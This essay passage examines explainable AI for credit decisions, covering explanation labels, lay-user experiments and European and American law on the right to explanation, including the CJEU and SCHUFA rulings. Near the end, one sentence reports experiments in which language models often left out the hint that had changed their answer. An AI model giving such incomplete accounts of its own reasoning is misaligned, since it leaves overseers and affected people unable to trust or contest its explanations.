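As a remedy, Gilpin and her coauthors propose a "nutrition label" for explanations. It would state what an explanation is for and rate its interpretability, accuracy, elaborateness (how much detail it gives) and faithfulness, so that readers could decide whether to trust it. The idea is sensible, but the label's contents are unsettled. Their example of an accurate explanation is one that is true to a faulty model, which sounds like faithfulness. An average rating also would not tell a borrower whether the explanation of their own case was correct.

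Günther and colleagues' explanation cards come closer to what a borrower could use. One card, based on a simple decision tree and German credit data, advises an applicant with no savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. It warns that this advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a new job or another dependant could also change the decision. Without this warning, an applicant might open both accounts on the same visit to the bank and never know why the second credit application failed. The provider is responsible for working out the conditions on the card, which is fairly easy for a small decision tree, because its branches show them, but would be harder for a deep network.

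### What experiments with lay people have found

Gilpin, Paley and colleagues argue that people accept poor explanations, and cite an experiment from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). The researchers had someone approach 120 people at a university copying machine and ask to go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the person gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

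Gilpin, Paley and colleagues conclude that the human standard for a good explanation is "shockingly low", but the 1978 copying-machine experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. When the favour was large, 24% of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or no reason, while 42% agreed when told the person was in a rush. The result for small favours also comes from groups of only 15 or 16 people. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984) reports two further copying-machine studies, with 42 and 96 people, that failed to reproduce the original result. In another, with 82 people, more agreed when told "because I feel really sick" than "because I don't want to wait", so people were paying attention to the content of the reason. A refused loan matters far more than a short wait at a copier, and the 1978 results suggest that people pay more attention when more is at stake.

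Recent experiments with AI systems are better evidence. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues had 236 online participants estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's prediction. Others also saw scores for how much each feature mattered, a counterfactual with exact values, or a counterfactual with ranges of values. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. The group with exact counterfactuals, the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed, also did better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

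Participants then had to predict the AI's valuations of new houses, and no kind of explanation made them significantly better at it. This task tests more directly whether they understood the model, and the result suggests that the ranges helped them use individual predictions without teaching them how the AI worked. Röber and colleagues call ranges clearly superior, but they found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation. Nearly all their participants had university degrees, and none had a personal stake in the valuations.

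*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) tested explanations on loan decisions. Participants who received counterfactuals reported understanding the explanations less well than those who saw which features mattered. Self-reports are a weak measure of understanding, but the result gives some reason to doubt the common assumption that lay people find counterfactuals intuitive.

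Explanations can also make people worse at noticing a bad system. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and that everyone else will pass. Its accuracy is 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% it would get by predicting that everyone will pass.

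They showed 83 online participants eight candidates and the model's predictions, and asked whether each candidate would pass. One group saw little beyond the candidate's profile and the prediction. Another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it helped participants judge whether the model was fair.

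The group with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89% of the time, compared with 75% in the other groups. They also reported more trust in it than the group with the least information. In that group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the others. Ratings of gender bias and of overall ethics did not differ significantly between groups. The study shows that an explanation can mislead even when every statement in it is true. It does not show that good explanations fail, because no group received a *relevant* explanation.

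Some explanations made people rely more on the AI in both the house-price and bar-exam experiments. This was probably reasonable for house prices, where people tended to make larger errors on their own, but clearly unreasonable for the bar exam. No participant in either experiment was asked to contest a decision about themselves, so the link between explanation and recourse remains largely untested. The bar-exam results are still discouraging, because even participants who sensed a problem could not correctly say how the model worked, and a vague suspicion is a weak basis for a complaint. The counterfactual "If you had been white, the model would have predicted a pass" would have given a rejected candidate much more to go on.

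## The legal right to an explanation

A right to explanation entitles people to learn how an organisation reached an automated or AI-assisted decision about them. Gilpin and colleagues write that the GDPR includes this right and obliges companies using AI to give reasonable explanations. They cite a 2016 paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman and treat the matter as settled, but lawyers had been arguing since at least 2017 about whether the right existed, and the EU's highest court did not rule on the question until 2025.

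### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when a contract makes the decision necessary. The company must then let the person ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

Articles 13, 14 and 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, and about their significance and envisaged consequences. The company must provide this information without being asked under Articles 13 and 14, and on request under Article 15. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory text that helps courts interpret a law but creates no rights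 by itself.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argue that the law contains no such right in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguish explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision after it is made. Companies must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they collect someone's data, before any decision exists, so it can only be general. They read Article 15 the same way because it repeats the wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which lie in the future. The safeguards listed in Article 22 do not include an explanation, although the European Parliament had proposed one, which suggests that lawmakers left it out on purpose. They conclude that the regulation gives people only a limited "right to be informed". The three were open to a stronger right, and Wachter and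 Mittelstadt helped write the proposal for counterfactual explanations that same year, partly because they thought the law did not guarantee enough.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argue that the information must be meaningful to its recipient, who usually has no technical training, and must at least help that person exercise other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubt that general and individual explanations can be separated, because anyone with a full account of how a system works and a person's data can work out the decision about that person.

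The invented lending rule from the previous section supports their argument. An applicant who knows the rule can work out their own score and see exactly what lowered it. The argument is weaker for a deep network, because nobody could read a full account of the system. Their point about usefulness still holds, and the court reached the same conclusion.

### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had found the customer's credit standing too low. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by giving the customer neither meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequate reasons for withholding it. A second Austrian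 court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the CJEU what the agency had to hand over.

According to the SAFE Finance Blog, an expert appointed by the Austrian court said Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose the personal data behind each feature in its model, the customer's value for each feature, and exactly how the model turned those values into a score. The company would also have had to give the range of raw data that produced the same value, and a list of other consumers scored under the same rules. A specialist could have used this information to check the score thoroughly, but most customers could not have used it, and the list of other consumers would have exposed their data.

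The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the agency must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. This description is meant to let people understand and challenge the decision. The ruling settles the main point against Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, because it entitles the customer to an explanation of a decision about themselves. Gilpin and colleagues were therefore right about the law, though in 2018 they were more confident than its text justified.

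The ruling comes close to the paper's idea of an outside explanation, which must be understandable, true to the model and able to answer "why". The phrase "actually applied" means that the explanation must be true to the model. A lender that fits a simple model to its network and describes only the simple one does not clearly meet that standard, although the press release does not specify how much error an approximation may contain. The court also held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The same objection applies to a printout of ResNet's parameters.

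The court was more cautious on the "why" question. It said it *could* be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation answers the workshop paper's second question, how the output could have changed. But the court did not require one, so a refused applicant may not be told that another $1,000 a month would have been enough.

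The Dun & Bradstreet case also involved trade secrets, an obstacle the workshop paper never mentions. The paper treats opacity as a technical problem, as though companies would explain their models if they could. The CJEU held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides whether the customer may see it. The court also held that national law cannot rule out access in every case involving a trade secret.

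### When a credit score counts as a decision

These duties apply to automated decisions, but a credit agency does not itself refuse loans. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("transparency only once it hurts"), describes how German banks, when rejected customers asked, pointed to the score from SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency. SCHUFA replied that it supplied only a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

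The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023. SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies* reports the court's holding that scoring can itself be an automated individual decision, which the GDPR prohibits in principle. This applies when the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make or end a contract. The agency therefore keeps its duties even when a bank employee clicks "reject", if the score effectively determined the decision.

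But the court left national judges to decide when a score had played that role, and PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* found German courts divided two years later. Applicants could hardly prove it because they had no access to the bank's internal records. Some did succeed, including a person whose loan application was rejected after SCHUFA gave them a score of 85.96%. In November 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden held that SCHUFA had not properly explained the score. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the decision requires the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain the specific factors and their weights.

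Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the question in four cases on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the facts from the written judgments. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with their stored data, the scores it had passed to companies over the previous year, and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. Each letter also gave a "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The letters partly indicated what had counted against a person but did not show how SCHUFA had arrived at the ratings or combined them.

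A higher court in Dresden had largely sided with the claimants. The federal court overturned the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA, and ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that all four cases must be heard again in Dresden. SCHUFA won its appeals, but the federal court's reasoning still limits what it can keep secret. If a score determined whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling its method a business secret.

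The judges also made it easier for consumers to prove their case. Rijo reports that they named six regional appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. Hubrig compares the new rule to thunder and lightning. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and a refusal follows immediately, courts will presume that the score caused the refusal. This presumption probably matters more to refused applicants than any improvement in explanation methods, because without it many of them could not prove they were owed an explanation.

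The same rulings do little for people who have not yet been refused anything. The federal court doubted whether the right covers the base score, and Hubrig objects that people can look inside the system only after it has harmed them. She has a point, since somebody planning to apply for a mortgage next year could use the information now. But the court's view has some basis in the GDPR, which guarantees information about a system's logic only where there is an automated decision. The workshop paper doesn't raise this problem, because its loan applicant has already been rejected.

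SCHUFA has meanwhile been replacing its old model with a simpler one. PwC Legal describes the new score as based on 12 factors, including the number of current accounts and the date of the latest credit enquiry, and designed to be explainable, transparent, fair and open to influence by the consumer. Using a short list of known factors makes the score far easier to explain, and simplifying the model in this way may be the most effective response to the law. But consumers who understand their score can't always change it, because three of the factors are their age, the age of their SCHUFA record and the age of their oldest credit card, which change only with time.

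### Newer duties in Europe and older ones in the United States

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives people an explicit right to explanation. They can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

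This right covers decisions that a person makes with a machine's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not always cover. The list includes recruitment, so a European applicant rejected by a recruiter who relied on something like Amazon's star ratings could ask for an explanation. It does not include self-driving cars or, generally, software that diagnoses cancer, which the Act treats as high-risk under its rules for medical devices and other regulated products. Even where Article 86 applies, an employer might satisfy it by saying that the rating counted for half of the decision and an interview for the rest. The applicant would then know the system's role in the decision but not why it gave them two stars.

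Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Days earlier, an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the Act's duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, among the remedies, so there is a good argument that it now applies. The counterargument is that a right concerning high-risk systems has little practical effect while the rules for those systems are postponed. Even if Article 86 applies, people may not know to ask for an explanation, as Amazon's applicants did not, because the duty to tell them that such a system is being used on them is among the postponed rules.

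Article 86 matters less for loans because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. According to Górski, the main provision for credit scoring is Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, which countries had to apply from 20 November 2026. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) shows that in April a committee was still reporting on Germany's bill to implement the directive, five months after the deadline for passing it. A new German rule on scoring also took effect on 20 November.

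The directive requires lenders to give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the result, which is fairly close to the recourse that the workshop paper demands. The duty applies whenever an assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so borrowers don't have to show that a score was decisive. But it covers only consumer credit, so someone refused a flat or an ordinary phone contract still depends on the GDPR.

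In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed loosening Article 22 itself. According to PPC Land's *German court permits telecoms to share customer data with SCHUFA for fraud*, the change would let companies automate decisions needed for a contract even if a human could make them. People would then have fewer grounds for objecting to automation as such and would depend more on learning what went wrong in their own case.

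American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Gilpin and colleagues mention the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to say so and to disclose the score it used and the main factors that lowered it. They do not mention the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is closer to their example because it entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. Under the official interpretation of its rules, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, withdrew its guidance that using a complex algorithm does not excuse vague reasons,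 but the statute still requires lenders to give specific ones.

### Explanation or justification

Górski thinks much of this effort has the wrong target. He argues that technical explanations suit developers, as the workshop paper also said, but he doubts better ones would help. In earlier research he cites, lawyers saw legal texts with the passages that most influenced a software classification highlighted, and they were unsure what to make of the highlights. Lawyers work with facts, evidence and chains of argument, not highlighted words. A bank that passes such output to its customers may formally comply with the law while telling them nothing they can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

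His alternative rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge has to give reasons that follow from the facts and the law, not a record of the mental process behind the ruling, and cannot simply report that an expert witness decided the case. Górski wants a bank that buys a credit score from another company to do the same, by setting out the relevant facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument connecting them to the refusal. He finds support in European data protection guidelines, under which companies should say what categories of data they use and why those categories are pertinent.

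This fills a gap in the workshop paper, because an applicant who wants to contest the use of postcodes needs to know how the lender justifies it. Górski also gives a reasonable account of what "meaningful" should mean to someone with no interest in the mathematics.

The comparison with judges fails, however, when the law forbids particular causes. An appeal court can often decide whether a judge's reasons support the judgment without knowing what else was on the judge's mind. But when the law forbids a lender to refuse people because of their ethnicity, whether a refusal was lawful depends on what actually caused it. Suppose a model rejects an applicant because of a feature that stands in for ethnicity, and the bank's letter cites a missed payment and the duty to lend responsibly. Every sentence in the letter could be accurate, and the applicant would still not know what to challenge. Górski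 himself gives an example in which a technical explanation reveals that a model counts age against people, which he notes they could use in court. A justification written without that explanation might have hidden the age penalty.

The danger is greater if software writes the letter. Górski suggests that language models could turn technical output into justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Such rules could catch a false statement about the applicant's income, but they would not necessarily catch an omission. In the Anthropic experiments described earlier, models often left out the hint that had changed their answer.

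A lender therefore has to find out what determined a score before it can defend the result. Under the invented rule, it would tell the applicant that one missed payment took three points off their score, and give its evidence that people who miss payments are more likely to default. The applicant could then dispute either the payment record or the evidence.
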